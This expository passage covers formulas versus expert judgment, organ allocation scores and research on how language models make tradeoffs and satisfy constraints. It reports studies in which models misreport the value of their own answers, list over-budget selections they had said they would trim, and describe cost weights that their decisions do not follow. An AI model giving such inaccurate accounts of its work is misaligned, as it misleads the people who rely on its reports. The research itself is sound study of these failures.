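If the copy's correlation with job performance is 0.50 and *v* is 0.5, the expert's correlation is 0.41. Averaging the judgments of four such experts whose random variations are independent divides *v* by four and raises the correlation to 0.47. Kuncel and colleagues think averaging several raters is the most promising way to improve human judgment.

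Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that experts' judgments usually contained little or no useful information beyond what a weighted sum captured. This suggests that when experts weight factors unevenly, they usually don't have good reasons for varying the weights.

Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. The financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when another psychologist rescaled them, most of the copies beat the officers. But the ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than either, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

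### Why equal weights often work

Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" otherwise. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested improper sums with random weights. They put every measure on a common scale, made sure each counted in the right direction, and drew the weights 10,000 times for each task. They also tried equal weights. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

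| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

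Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, so the judges' particular weights contributed little. Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four tasks. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges' figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

A short calculation shows why equal weights lose so little. Take two uncorrelated measures, *X* and *Y*, each with a variance of 1, and suppose that the best formula is 2*X* + *Y*. Its correlation with the equal-weight formula *X* + *Y* is

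(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95.

If the best formula correlates 0.50 with the outcome, a formula with equal weights still correlates about 0.47 (0.95 × 0.50). In practice nobody knows the best weights, and weights fitted to a small sample may be further from them than equal weights are. Dawes says it takes 15 or 20 cases per measure before fitted weights are likely to predict better than equal weights.

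Dawes adds that the result seems to hold generally as long as the measures are not negatively correlated, a condition that matters a great deal for tradeoffs. The figure of 0.95 rises to 0.98 if *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, as two exam marks might. It falls to 0.87 if the correlation is −0.5, and to 0.57 if it is −0.9.

Objectives that trade off are usually negatively correlated. Once the analyst has removed dominated options, any remaining option that does better on one of two objectives does worse on the other. Across clinic plans A, B and C, the correlation between North's benefit and South's is −0.99. The plans rank A, B, C if North gets twice South's weight, and C, B, A if South gets twice North's. The council's choice therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, whereas a university that picks students using equal weights can expect nearly the same class as with the best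 weights.

### What if the formula misses something?

Meehl raised the best-known objection to formulas in the 1954 book itself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that the professor has a broken leg and is immobilized in a hip cast, so nobody would stick with the formula. Each such fact is too rare to include in a formula, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a lot of people.

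Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but doubt that experts can usually improve on a formula by overruling it. If an expert overrules the formula in 20 of 100 yes-or-no predictions and is right in 12 of those 20, the formula is right in only 8, and the expert finishes four ahead. Experts do not finish ahead in the studies, so they cannot be right more often than wrong when they disagree with the formula. A broken leg is easy to verify and everyone agrees on what it prevents, but a parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed is hard to verify, and people don't all agree on what it implies.

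Experts may still sometimes be right to overrule a formula. Some disagreements come from a real broken leg, a decisive fact the formula leaves out, and others only from uneven weighting. The second kind may hide the value of the first. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts overrule the formula only when the evidence is very clear, though they knew of no study that had tested this. The clinic in South is a good example of when to overrule the formula. If the planners' scores missed the fact that South has no doctor, anyone can check that fact and see why it matters.

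Another objection is that a formula goes out of date when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence of this in hiring, and that moderate changes in the ideal weights do little harm. They argue that even if it did happen, experts could supply new weights for the formula.

Experts also do work that the formula depends on. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and gave each case an overall rating of severity. These ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' coded observations did. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

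### When no later outcome can settle the matter

All these studies could measure whether formulas or experts did better because there was a later outcome to check against, such as a firm's bankruptcy or a student's grade. If the council builds A instead of B, even a perfect record of what followed would not show whether North's gain was worth South's loss. The studies therefore support using a formula to predict how each plan will affect each district, but they do not show that a formula is better at deciding how much each district should count.

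Dawes recommends improper formulas even when nobody can measure the goal, and gives an example involving a conflict of values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping someone from shooting back, but civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. The bullet with the highest score was better than the standard one on all three, and every party accepted it.

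That success depended less on the weights than it might seem, because the new bullet dominated the old one and so was an improvement under any positive weights. But eight bullets were Pareto-optimal, and the equal weights determined which one Denver chose. No later outcome could prove that choice correct. The parties' agreement was a good reason to accept it, but a different kind of reason from a high correlation.

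Researchers who study organ allocation sometimes deliberately stop at this point. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a project in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing out donated livers in the United States and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance livers travelled. They identified the dominated rules and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

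Wang also argues that some choices have no best answer and are not ties either. Suppose a councillor cannot choose between A and B. The price of building materials then falls, and A's benefit to North rises from 9 to 9.1. If A and B had been tied, the councillor would now choose A. If the councillor still can't choose, the plans were never tied. A weighted sum cannot represent this kind of indecision, because it always scores two plans as equal or one as higher.

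Consistency has value even when there is no right answer. If two patients are alike in every relevant way, a doctor who favours one on Monday but would have favoured the other on Tuesday is treating somebody unfairly. A language model that varied in the same way would also be unfair, though none of these studies tested one. But a formula repeats its mistakes too, and when it distributes medical care, one mistake can affect thousands of people.

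### A good prediction of the wrong thing

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the commercial formulas that many American hospitals have used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The formula predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient would be. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the formula underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

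Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' medical records and found that Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

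The original formula predicted costs well for both groups, and would have done well in a study like Meehl's with cost as the outcome. The failure came from choosing cost as the objective, before anyone fitted any weights.

Britain's formula for allocating livers raises a similar problem about what to count. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the Transplant Benefit Score. It estimates how long each patient would survive over the next five years with a transplant and without one, and ranks patients by the difference. In 2023 the Financial Times reported complaints from patients and some doctors that the score puts younger people at a disadvantage.

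The five-year limit shows how this can happen. A 25-year-old might live two years without a transplant and forty with one, while a 60-year-old might live one year without and six with. The full gains are 38 years and 5 years. But the score counts only the first five years, so the younger patient gets credit for 5 − 2 = 3 years and the older one for 5 − 1 = 4. The older patient would come first even if every prediction were accurate. A short limit has some justification, because forecasts are less reliable for later years and a longer limit would favour the young. Better data can inform the choice of limit, but someone still has to decide how much the later years should count.

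### The lung score

The United States replaced its method of allocating donor lungs on 9 March 2023. Under the old rules, candidates within a set distance of the donor's hospital came first, and urgency decided the order among them. A patient just outside that boundary could rank below a much less ill patient just inside it. The new Composite Allocation Score removes the boundary and adds up points for five goals, set out in a briefing paper by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2021).

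| Goal | Original weight |
|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (urgency) | 25% |
| Survival after the transplant | 25% |
| Biological disadvantages, such as a rare match | 15% |
| Patient access, including priority for children | 25% |
| Efficiency of getting the lungs to the patient | 10% |

OPTN chose these weights with some care. According to Valapour and colleagues, who worked on the analysis, it inferred people's priorities from repeated exercises in making choices, which produced the 15% weight for biology. The committee then asked for simulations of how different weights for urgency, later survival and efficiency would affect patients.

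The error was in a simulation that did not screen out incompatible blood types. Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The simulation therefore made the prospects of type O patients look better than they were. The live system did screen out incompatible blood types, so type O patients received fewer lungs than the designers had expected.

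OPTN discovered this within months through routine monitoring. Transplants to type O patients fell from 308 before the change to 276 after it, although the total number of transplants rose, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. The OPTN board approved a correction on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later. The correction changed the scale that converts a patient's blood type into points, but not the goals, so that the scale better reflected how few donors a type O patient can use (OPTN, 2023). Transplants to type O patients then increased, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

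The size of the harm is in dispute. OPTN estimated that type O patients had about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months. A University of Colorado team put the total at 138, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The error lasted more than six months, but at OPTN's rate the total for that period would still be under 80.

Doctors can also ask a review board for extra points when they think the score misses something important about a patient, which is a formal way of handling broken-leg cases. Registrations with at least one such request rose from 38 to 120 under the new score, perhaps because the formula was missing more or because doctors were learning how to work with it.

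OPTN has since changed the weights. According to its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, both survival goals fell from 25% to 23.61% and biology fell from 15% to 14.17%. Each lost one eighteenth of its weight, and if patient access did too, efficiency rose from 10% to 15%. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objects in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board moved these points to efficiency without asking the public first and against the unanimous advice of its own lung committee. The foundation wrote to officials on 24 February 2026 to ask for an explanation. Monitoring can show which patients lose transplants under the new weights, but the board still has to explain why easier transport justifies that loss.

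## How close do models come to the calculated best choice?

Once the council has fixed its objective and limits, a program can calculate the best choice. A city with 20 projects has 2<sup>20</sup> possible selections, about a million, and a laptop can add up the cost and votes for each one within seconds. Researchers can then compare a model's choice with a known answer. A model that makes a worse choice has made a mistake, because the council set the priorities in advance.

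### Spending a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on public projects and the city funds a selection it can afford. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) had three openly available models choose the projects: LLaMA-3.1-70B, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of it, and Qwen2.5-72B. The 24 instances came from online experiments with real voters. Each had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

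The baseline was a greedy algorithm, which funds projects in order of benefit per dollar, starting with the highest, until nothing else fits. This doesn't always give the best result. If a city has 10,000 dollars, a bench that costs 1,000 and pleases 20 voters has a better ratio than a playground that costs 10,000 and pleases 70. The algorithm buys the bench and can't afford the playground. But it never falls short of the best total by more than the value of one project, so it is a reasonable baseline, and a model could in principle beat it.

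Damle and Faltings tested three prompts. In the greedy prompt, they told the model to follow the greedy algorithm. In the knapsack prompt, they described the task as filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items, though they also asked for projects in order of benefit per dollar. In the hill-climbing prompt, they asked for five small selections and then a final one built from the projects in them. They gave the models the votes as numbers, as sentences that GPT-4o had written from the numbers, or not at all. Without the votes, the models had only the project descriptions and each voter's age, sex and education.

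| What the model saw | Benefit to voters, relative to the baseline | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 0.67 | 80% |
| Votes in words | 0.70 | 75% |
| No votes | 0.68 | 72% |

An answer was valid if it had the right format and stayed within the budget. The prompt had a large effect that these averages don't show. When votes were given as numbers, Qwen's selections were worth 59% of the baseline under the greedy prompt and 90% under the knapsack prompt, although the two prompts describe almost the same steps.

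One run shows how a model could lose so much. LLaMA-3.1-70B was given the greedy prompt and a budget of $500,000. It chose six cheap projects, costing $8,000, $13,000, $40,000, $24,000, $25,000 and $27,000, and correctly subtracted each cost from what was left. With $363,000 remaining, it wrote that the next project would exceed the budget, and stopped without going through the rest. It had spent $137,000, while the greedy algorithm spent $481,400 on the same instance. Damle and Faltings found that models often stopped early in this way.

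The same run raises a doubt about the scoring. The model and the baseline both rank projects by benefit divided by cost, but they define benefit differently. The model treated a voter as gaining equally from every approved project, so it divided votes by cost and put the 8,000-dollar project with 38 votes first. The baseline treats a voter's gain as proportional to the project's cost, so the cost cancels out and it ranks the six projects the model chose by votes alone (48, 41, 40, 39, 38 and 36). The prompt equated benefit with approvals, which suggests the model's definition. Some of the shortfall under the greedy prompt may therefore come from this difference, although leaving 363,000 dollars unspent is a mistake under either definition.

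In another run, the same model chose five projects, calculated that they cost over $800,000, and wrote that it would keep only three. Its final answer still listed all five.

Damle and Faltings suggest that models may handle votes in words better than votes in numbers, but their results offer little support for this. Words scored about 0.02 higher on average, and did worse than numbers in five of the nine combinations of model and prompt. Much of the overall gain comes from NVIDIA's model with the knapsack prompt, which rose from 0.51 with numbers to 0.77 with words. Qwen, the strongest model, rose from 0.59 to 0.66 with the greedy prompt but fell from 0.90 to 0.79 with the knapsack prompt and from 0.88 to 0.77 with the hill-climbing prompt.

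More surprisingly, the models did about as well without any votes. They may have guessed sensibly what people of a given age and education would want, or they may have made little use of the votes when they had them. When the models guessed which projects were in the most popular quarter, 31% to 47% of their picks were right, compared with about 25% for random picks, so their guesses contained some information, but not much. A comparison with random affordable selections would show how much of the 0.68 comes from that information.

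### Balancing two goals over a hundred steps

A budget takes one decision, but some tradeoffs need a new decision every day, and a model can start well and go wrong later. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, looked for this in two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They used four simple simulations:

- **Sustainability:** the model harvests a resource that regrows better when more of it is left.
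- **One target:** the model keeps a level near its target while random changes push it up and down.
- **Two targets:** the model does the same for two independent levels.
- **Diminishing returns:** the model divides up to 10 units per step between two running totals. A unit earns less as its total grows, and the model loses points when the totals drift apart.

Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps in every simulation. At each step it saw the full history and a separate score for each objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and labelled the patterns they found. They published examples instead of failure rates, so their results show that certain failures happen, but not how often.

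Both models could usually hold one level near its target. With two levels, they sometimes kept raising one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it finished 227 above its target. In another run, its additions grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and by step 99 the second level was 10,984 too high. Under the simulation's scoring rule, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess. The model had access to both scores, and adding nothing would have been better.

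The diminishing-returns simulation produced a similar slide. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120 and at first divided its 10 units fairly evenly. Then it gave the first total 6, 7, 8 and 9 units in successive steps, and from step 11 it gave it all 10. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. The reward for growth is the logarithm, to base 1.01, of the final total divided by the starting total, so this run earned

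log<sub>1.01</sub>(1,076/110) + log<sub>1.01</sub>(154/120) ≈ 254.

Finishing with 615 in each total would have earned about 337 points. The penalty for imbalance also took away 460 points at the last step alone. The models did better when the instructions stressed balance, but in one such run GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one total from the sixth step on.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent actions. The steady rises in these runs are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment does not test it against the others. It also does not show that current models would fail in the same way, and the budgeting results may not apply to current models either.

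### Newer models without a solver

Unlike the five models above, the strongest models of 2026 reason at length before they answer. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 200 business problems, such as staffing shifts or choosing warehouses, without giving them a solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, respected every constraint in 65% of the problems and came within 0.1% of the best possible value in 30.5%. Answers that respected every constraint averaged between 89% and 96% of the best value, depending on the model.

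Later models break fewer limits on some tasks. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested models on 240 problems that required them to look up the facts and then make one decision. GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions were feasible 97.5% of the time but the best possible only 38.2% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 96.3% and 38.6%. ConstraintBench used different problems, so the rise from 65% there to 97.5% here doesn't measure progress.

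Missing information explains little of the remaining gap. GPT-5.6 Sol collected enough facts to determine the best answer in about 90% of its attempts, but still missed it in 58% of those attempts. In one routing problem, it found a route with less travel time than the best route but much higher costs for changing lines. This was a bad tradeoff under the task's rule for adding the two costs, which made the total 63.3% higher than the best route's.

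How often a model finds the best answer depends enormously on the kind of problem.

| Problem in AlgoWorlds | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy tickets that cover each requirement exactly once | 100% | 100% |
| Pick one site per zone within a shared capacity | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Assign jobs to vehicles | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Choose packages for linked groups of components | 6.9% | 22.2% |
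| Plan a journey with costs for changing lines | 1.4% | 0% |
| Choose lots that raise or lower each other's value | 0% | 9.7% |

The models were nearly perfect at choosing a site in each zone, which resembles the council's problem. They did badly on the journeys, where the cost of one leg depends on the leg before it. Xu and colleagues point out that theoretical difficulty does not predict this pattern. The work an exact algorithm needs can grow exponentially with problem size for the tickets but not for the journeys, yet the models did much better on the tickets.

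Problem size also matters. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, a 2026 study of power-allocation problems, models gave near-optimal answers to small problems, but one model reached the optimum in only about 3% of cases when there were 40 quantities to set.

Long lists of constraints are still hard for models that have to answer directly. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) asked 13 models for complete schedules in 1,132 problems. They used mostly default settings and told the models to write only the final schedule. GPT-5.5 did best, with feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems; the average was 15.2%. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the job-shop problems, in which jobs queue for machines, but only 4% of the hardest project schedules. More reasoning might have raised these figures.

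A feasible schedule could also be far worse than the best known one. On the plainest version of the problems, GPT-5.5's feasible schedules had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known value, but a mean gap of 747%. This could happen if nine in ten schedules were 4% worse than the best known and the tenth was about 7,400% worse. Someone who checked only the constraints would accept all ten.

### What breaks the constraints

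Tso and colleagues sorted 4,314 broken constraints from all six models. Project planning and crew assignment accounted for 2,758 of them, mostly because models gave tasks too little time, left work uncovered or divided it unevenly. Another 691 came from packing problems, where models often put items into bins that did not exist. A further 615 were mostly broken delivery windows, investment rules and rest periods. Only 105 were budget, capacity or ordering limits, and many of these were narrow misses in which a model opened slightly too many facilities.

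The largest group should be treated with some caution, because models from three companies made the same mistake about task length on nearly every project, and the wording of the problems may be partly to blame. A similar doubt applies to the warehouse problems, where 85% of answers were feasible but none were optimal. In the published example, the model must serve each customer from exactly one centre, but the mathematical version allows a customer's demand to be split between centres. If the reference solutions split demand, no answer that follows the instructions could match them.

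Travel plans combine many such small limits. *WorldTravel* (2026) sets 150 trips with 10 to 23 linked constraints each. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 32.7% of the trips, and people for 77.9%. Among feasible plans, the model's plans scored 85.3% for quality and people's scored 84.8%, so the model's weakness was meeting the constraints. In *TravelEval* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, fewer than 40% of model plans stayed within budget, compared with 62.7% and 92.2% for two baseline methods.

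### What code and solvers can fix

In ConstraintBench, each model misreported the value of its own answer in 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. GPT-5.2-pro once made a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. These errors matter most when a model reviews its own drafts, because a wrong total can make it keep a bad draft or throw away a good one. Arithmetic is the easiest part to hand to a program, since a few lines of code would recalculate the value.

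A program can also check the model's answer against the constraints and have the model repair it. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), doing this for all constraints raised the share of acceptable plans from 20% to 45% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Repairing only the budget raised that share from 25% to 35%, but the share of common-sense requirements that the plans met fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. A change that makes a trip cheaper can easily break another requirement. A solver avoids this problem because it handles all the constraints together.

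But a solver enforces only the constraints it is given, as with the clinic program that left out the budget. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) compares model-written programs with correct ones, part by part. GPT-5, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.1 all wrote correct programs for the knapsack problem. On another problem, GPT-5 included only 75% of the constraints and still got the best value, presumably because the missing constraints didn't affect that answer.

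Stopping too early is harder to eliminate. A solver such as Gurobi, which supplied the reference answers for ConstraintBench, keeps searching until it has proved that no better solution exists. On very large problems that proof can take too long, so someone has to decide when to stop. If a model writes and runs the search program, it may make that decision badly.

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on a factory scheduling problem with 100 jobs, each of which had to visit 1,000 machines in order. The models could write any code they liked but could not use a commercial solver. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can be shorter than that. In the best session, the model's first four programs tried to shorten the schedule directly and got it down only to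 592,865. After 42 minutes, the model switched to fixing a finishing time and searching for a schedule in which no two jobs needed the same machine at once. Whenever the program found one, it lowered the finishing time and searched again. The epsilon-constraint method likewise turns objectives into limits. The session reached 527,000, 0.9% above the theoretical minimum, in 102 minutes and for about $10.

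Albrecht and colleagues then ran the model's program, unchanged, on ten schedules of the same size. Given the same computing time as two commercial solvers, its results were 0% to 1.8% above the minimum, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4% to 4.4% for Hexaly. On problems like these, a model that writes code can therefore outperform off-the-shelf solvers, although CP Optimizer remained better on one group of problems with transport robots. Every problem had a single objective, which was to finish as early as possible.

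On a smaller factory problem, three of ten sessions also stopped early, after 12 to 21 minutes of their five hours, and all three produced worse schedules than the best published one. The best session beat the published schedule. A rule that keeps the search running until time is up would prevent these early stops, with little downside.

Earlier in the year, *FrontierOR* (2026) found less favourable results for model-written programs. The programs usually ran, but as the problems grew, they were less able to satisfy the constraints and find good answers.

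Code should also help with losing track over many steps. In BioBlue, a short program could add whatever a level lacked, add nothing otherwise, and apply the same rule at step 99 as at step 1. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Albrecht and colleagues, who left a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to improve the factory schedules for 24 hours. The model revised the search program and found provably optimal schedules for two more of the ten problems. Since the program did the searching and a separate checker verified every schedule, this is better evidence of how well models manage code than of how well they make each decision themselves.

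For participatory budgeting, a model can write the selection rule instead of choosing the projects. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had a model write many such rules as code. They scored each rule on past votes and showed the model the better ones to improve on. On more than 600 real instances, the resulting rules generally gave voters more total benefit than existing hand-designed rules, at a similar level of fairness. The researchers, not the model, decided to include a penalty for unfair results in the score.

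## Do models apply the weights they are given?

A model can respect the budget, add correctly and still trade one district against the other at a rate the council did not choose. Suppose the council asks for equal weights, which select A, and the model answers "B". It may have made a slip, or it may be giving South more weight than the council wanted. It takes a long series of answers to distinguish the two, because slips can favor either district, while a different weighting favors the same one each time.

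### Reading weights off choices

Implied weights are the weights that best explain a series of choices. Researchers usually estimate them with a logit model, which assumes that the chooser adds up weighted objectives and then decides with some randomness, so that close calls can go either way. If the first of two plans gives North *d*<sub>N</sub> more points than the second and South *d*<sub>S</sub> more, the probability *P* of choosing the first satisfies

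ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*<sub>N</sub>*d*<sub>N</sub> + *b*<sub>S</sub>*d*<sub>S</sub>.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and the coefficients *b*<sub>N</sub> and *b*<sub>S</sub> are what the researcher wants to find.

Suppose the council asks a model to choose between A and B in 100 separate conversations, telling it each time to count the districts equally, and the model picks A 27 times. The logarithm of the odds, 27 to 73, is about −1. Plan A gives North four more points and South three fewer, so 4*b*<sub>N</sub> − 3*b*<sub>S</sub> = −1. The council then tries another pair, in which the first plan gives North four more points and South two fewer, and the model picks each plan 50 times. The logarithm of even odds is 0, so 4*b*<sub>N</sub> − 2*b*<sub>S</sub> = 0. Solving the two equations gives *b*<sub>N</sub> = 0.5 and *b*<sub>S</sub> = 1. A point for South counts twice as much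 as a point for North, so the implied weights are 1/3 for North and 2/3 for South instead of 1/2 each. When there are more pairs than unknowns, a computer finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

The ratio of the coefficients gives the implied weights, and the size of the coefficients shows how consistently the model chooses. A model with coefficients of 5 and 10 would have the same implied weights but would pick A over B only about once in 22,000 trials. A model with coefficients of 1 and 1 would have exactly the weights the council asked for but would still pick B in 27% of trials, so someone who only counted its wrong answers might conclude that it had ignored the instruction.

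### The cost of a missed illness

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin and colleagues, applies this method to medical diagnosis, where the objectives are mistakes to avoid. The four tasks were to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes (or its early stage), a fever, or colic. The fever and colic cases involved children and came from probability models that clinicians had specified; the others came from patient records and a health survey. The AI model could answer yes or no, or defer the decision, so there were three penalties: for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), for a false negative (missing an illness) and for deferring.

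Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is *p*, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for "yes", 4*p* for "no" and 0.5 for deferring. The answer with the lowest average penalty is therefore "no" when *p* is below 0.125, "yes" when it is above 0.5, and deferral in between. A model that decides differently could be using different penalties or a different estimate of *p*, so Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability in a separate conversation.

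They then fitted costs to each model's decisions and counted how many of those decisions the costs and the model's own probabilities would have produced. They repeated the count with costs that the model proposed when asked. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Matches costs it proposed | Matches fitted costs | Matches fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
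|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The proposed costs predicted the models' decisions poorly. All the models put the cost of a missed illness, relative to a false positive, higher than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient did not reliably help. GPT-5 at high effort stayed at 57.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 32.4%.

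The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they were derived from the same decisions they are tested against. The models were also asked what the costs should be in a diagnosis-support system, so they may have described an ideal rather than their own behaviour. A doctor could sincerely call a missed illness ten times worse than a false alarm and still not make decisions that way. But whatever the reason for the mismatch, a hospital that used the proposed costs to predict a model's decisions would be wrong just as often.

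GPT-5 at minimal effort had the lowest figure, with decisions that matched the costs it had proposed less than a third of the time. Random slips cannot explain this, because picking among the three answers at random would match any rule a third of the time. On the diabetes cases, its decisions never matched the proposed costs, while the fitted costs matched 98.6% of them. A model can be this consistent without weighing anything. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero describes that behaviour well.

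The 100% figure calls for similar caution. When the prompt included GPT-5's own probability estimate, all of its decisions at high effort were consistent with a single set of costs, but those costs differed from the ones that fitted its earlier decisions. The models deferred less often when given a number, so the fitted cost of deferral was higher. The estimate added no medical information, yet including it changed the tradeoff. It is therefore hard to say which set of costs is really the model's, and safer to attribute implied costs to the model and prompt together.

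### Telling a model the costs

Yamin and colleagues also put specific error weights in the prompt, fitted the models' decisions again, and measured in doublings how far the fitted ratio moved toward the stated one. If a model's decisions first imply that a missed illness is twice as bad as a false positive, and the prompt says it is eight times as bad, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there, 16 overshoots, and 1 moves in the wrong direction. They called a result on target if it covered 80% to 120% of the distance, which in this example is a ratio between about 6 and 10.6.

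The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but the distance varied widely. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to reach the target, though its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. At minimal effort, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely of the four to fall short. Llama overshot most often, and DeepSeek-R1 most often went the wrong way. Wrong moves were more common for the balance between missed illnesses and false positives than for the cost of deferring. Even the newly fitted costs matched only 74% to 77% of the decisions, so the decisions were not especially consistent either.

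A program could instead take the model's probability for each patient, calculate the expected cost of each of the three answers and return the one with the lowest. Yamin and colleagues simulated this and scored the resulting decisions by whether each patient had the condition. The simulated reduction in cost had a correlation of 0.56 with the reduction that models achieved when the prompt stated the costs, so prompting tended to help most where the program would have helped most, but the relationship was loose. When they repeated the simulation using the costs implied by the prompted models' decisions instead of those in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91.

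The second result suggests why prompting fell short of the simulation. The models mostly followed a set of costs slightly different from the one in the prompt. A program would remove that error because it applies the stated costs exactly. The correlations don't show how much this would help, though, and a program can still decide badly if the probabilities it receives are wrong. With the costs in the example above, if the model reports a 10% chance of illness and the true chance is 30%, the program answers "no" at an average cost of 1.2, when deferring would have cost 0.5.

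The program should also ask for the probability without saying how bad each outcome would be. How likely a patient is to be ill does not depend on how bad it would be to miss the illness. But when Yamin and colleagues included this information in the probability question, the answers typically changed by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model, with Llama's changing most. Repeating the question without the information typically changed the answers by about 0.1.

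Correcting the probability in a prompt can also change the model's implied costs. When the researchers gave the models reference probabilities, the benefit did not match what better probabilities alone would predict (the correlation was −0.26). After they accounted for the change in implied costs that the supplied number caused, the correlation was 0.75. In a program, someone can replace a bad probability without changing the costs.

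These models are more than a year old, but a related problem appears in newer ones. If a right answer gains one point, a refusal gains nothing and a wrong answer loses one, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *UtilityBench* (2026) scored models in domains with different penalties for mistakes and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each kept a broadly stable tendency to answer or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped its score where penalties were small, and Gemini's caution became more valuable as penalties grew. A stable tendency counts as a failure to apply weights only if the model was given the penalties, so this is weaker evidence than the diagnosis study.

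### The reason a model gives

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether the attribute a model names as most important is the one that best explains its choice. They gave the models a broad goal, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, but no weights. The study therefore tests whether models report their own tradeoffs accurately, not whether they apply the weights they are given.

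Each problem offered two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, which Freedman and Toni rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on all four. Each problem appeared in four arrangements, which varied the order of the attributes and which option came first, and the models answered each arrangement three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with little or no reasoning and with more. For every combination of model, reasoning setting and theme (drugs, policies or software), Freedman and Toni fitted a logit model to the answers on 400 problems and used it to try to predict the answers on 100 others.

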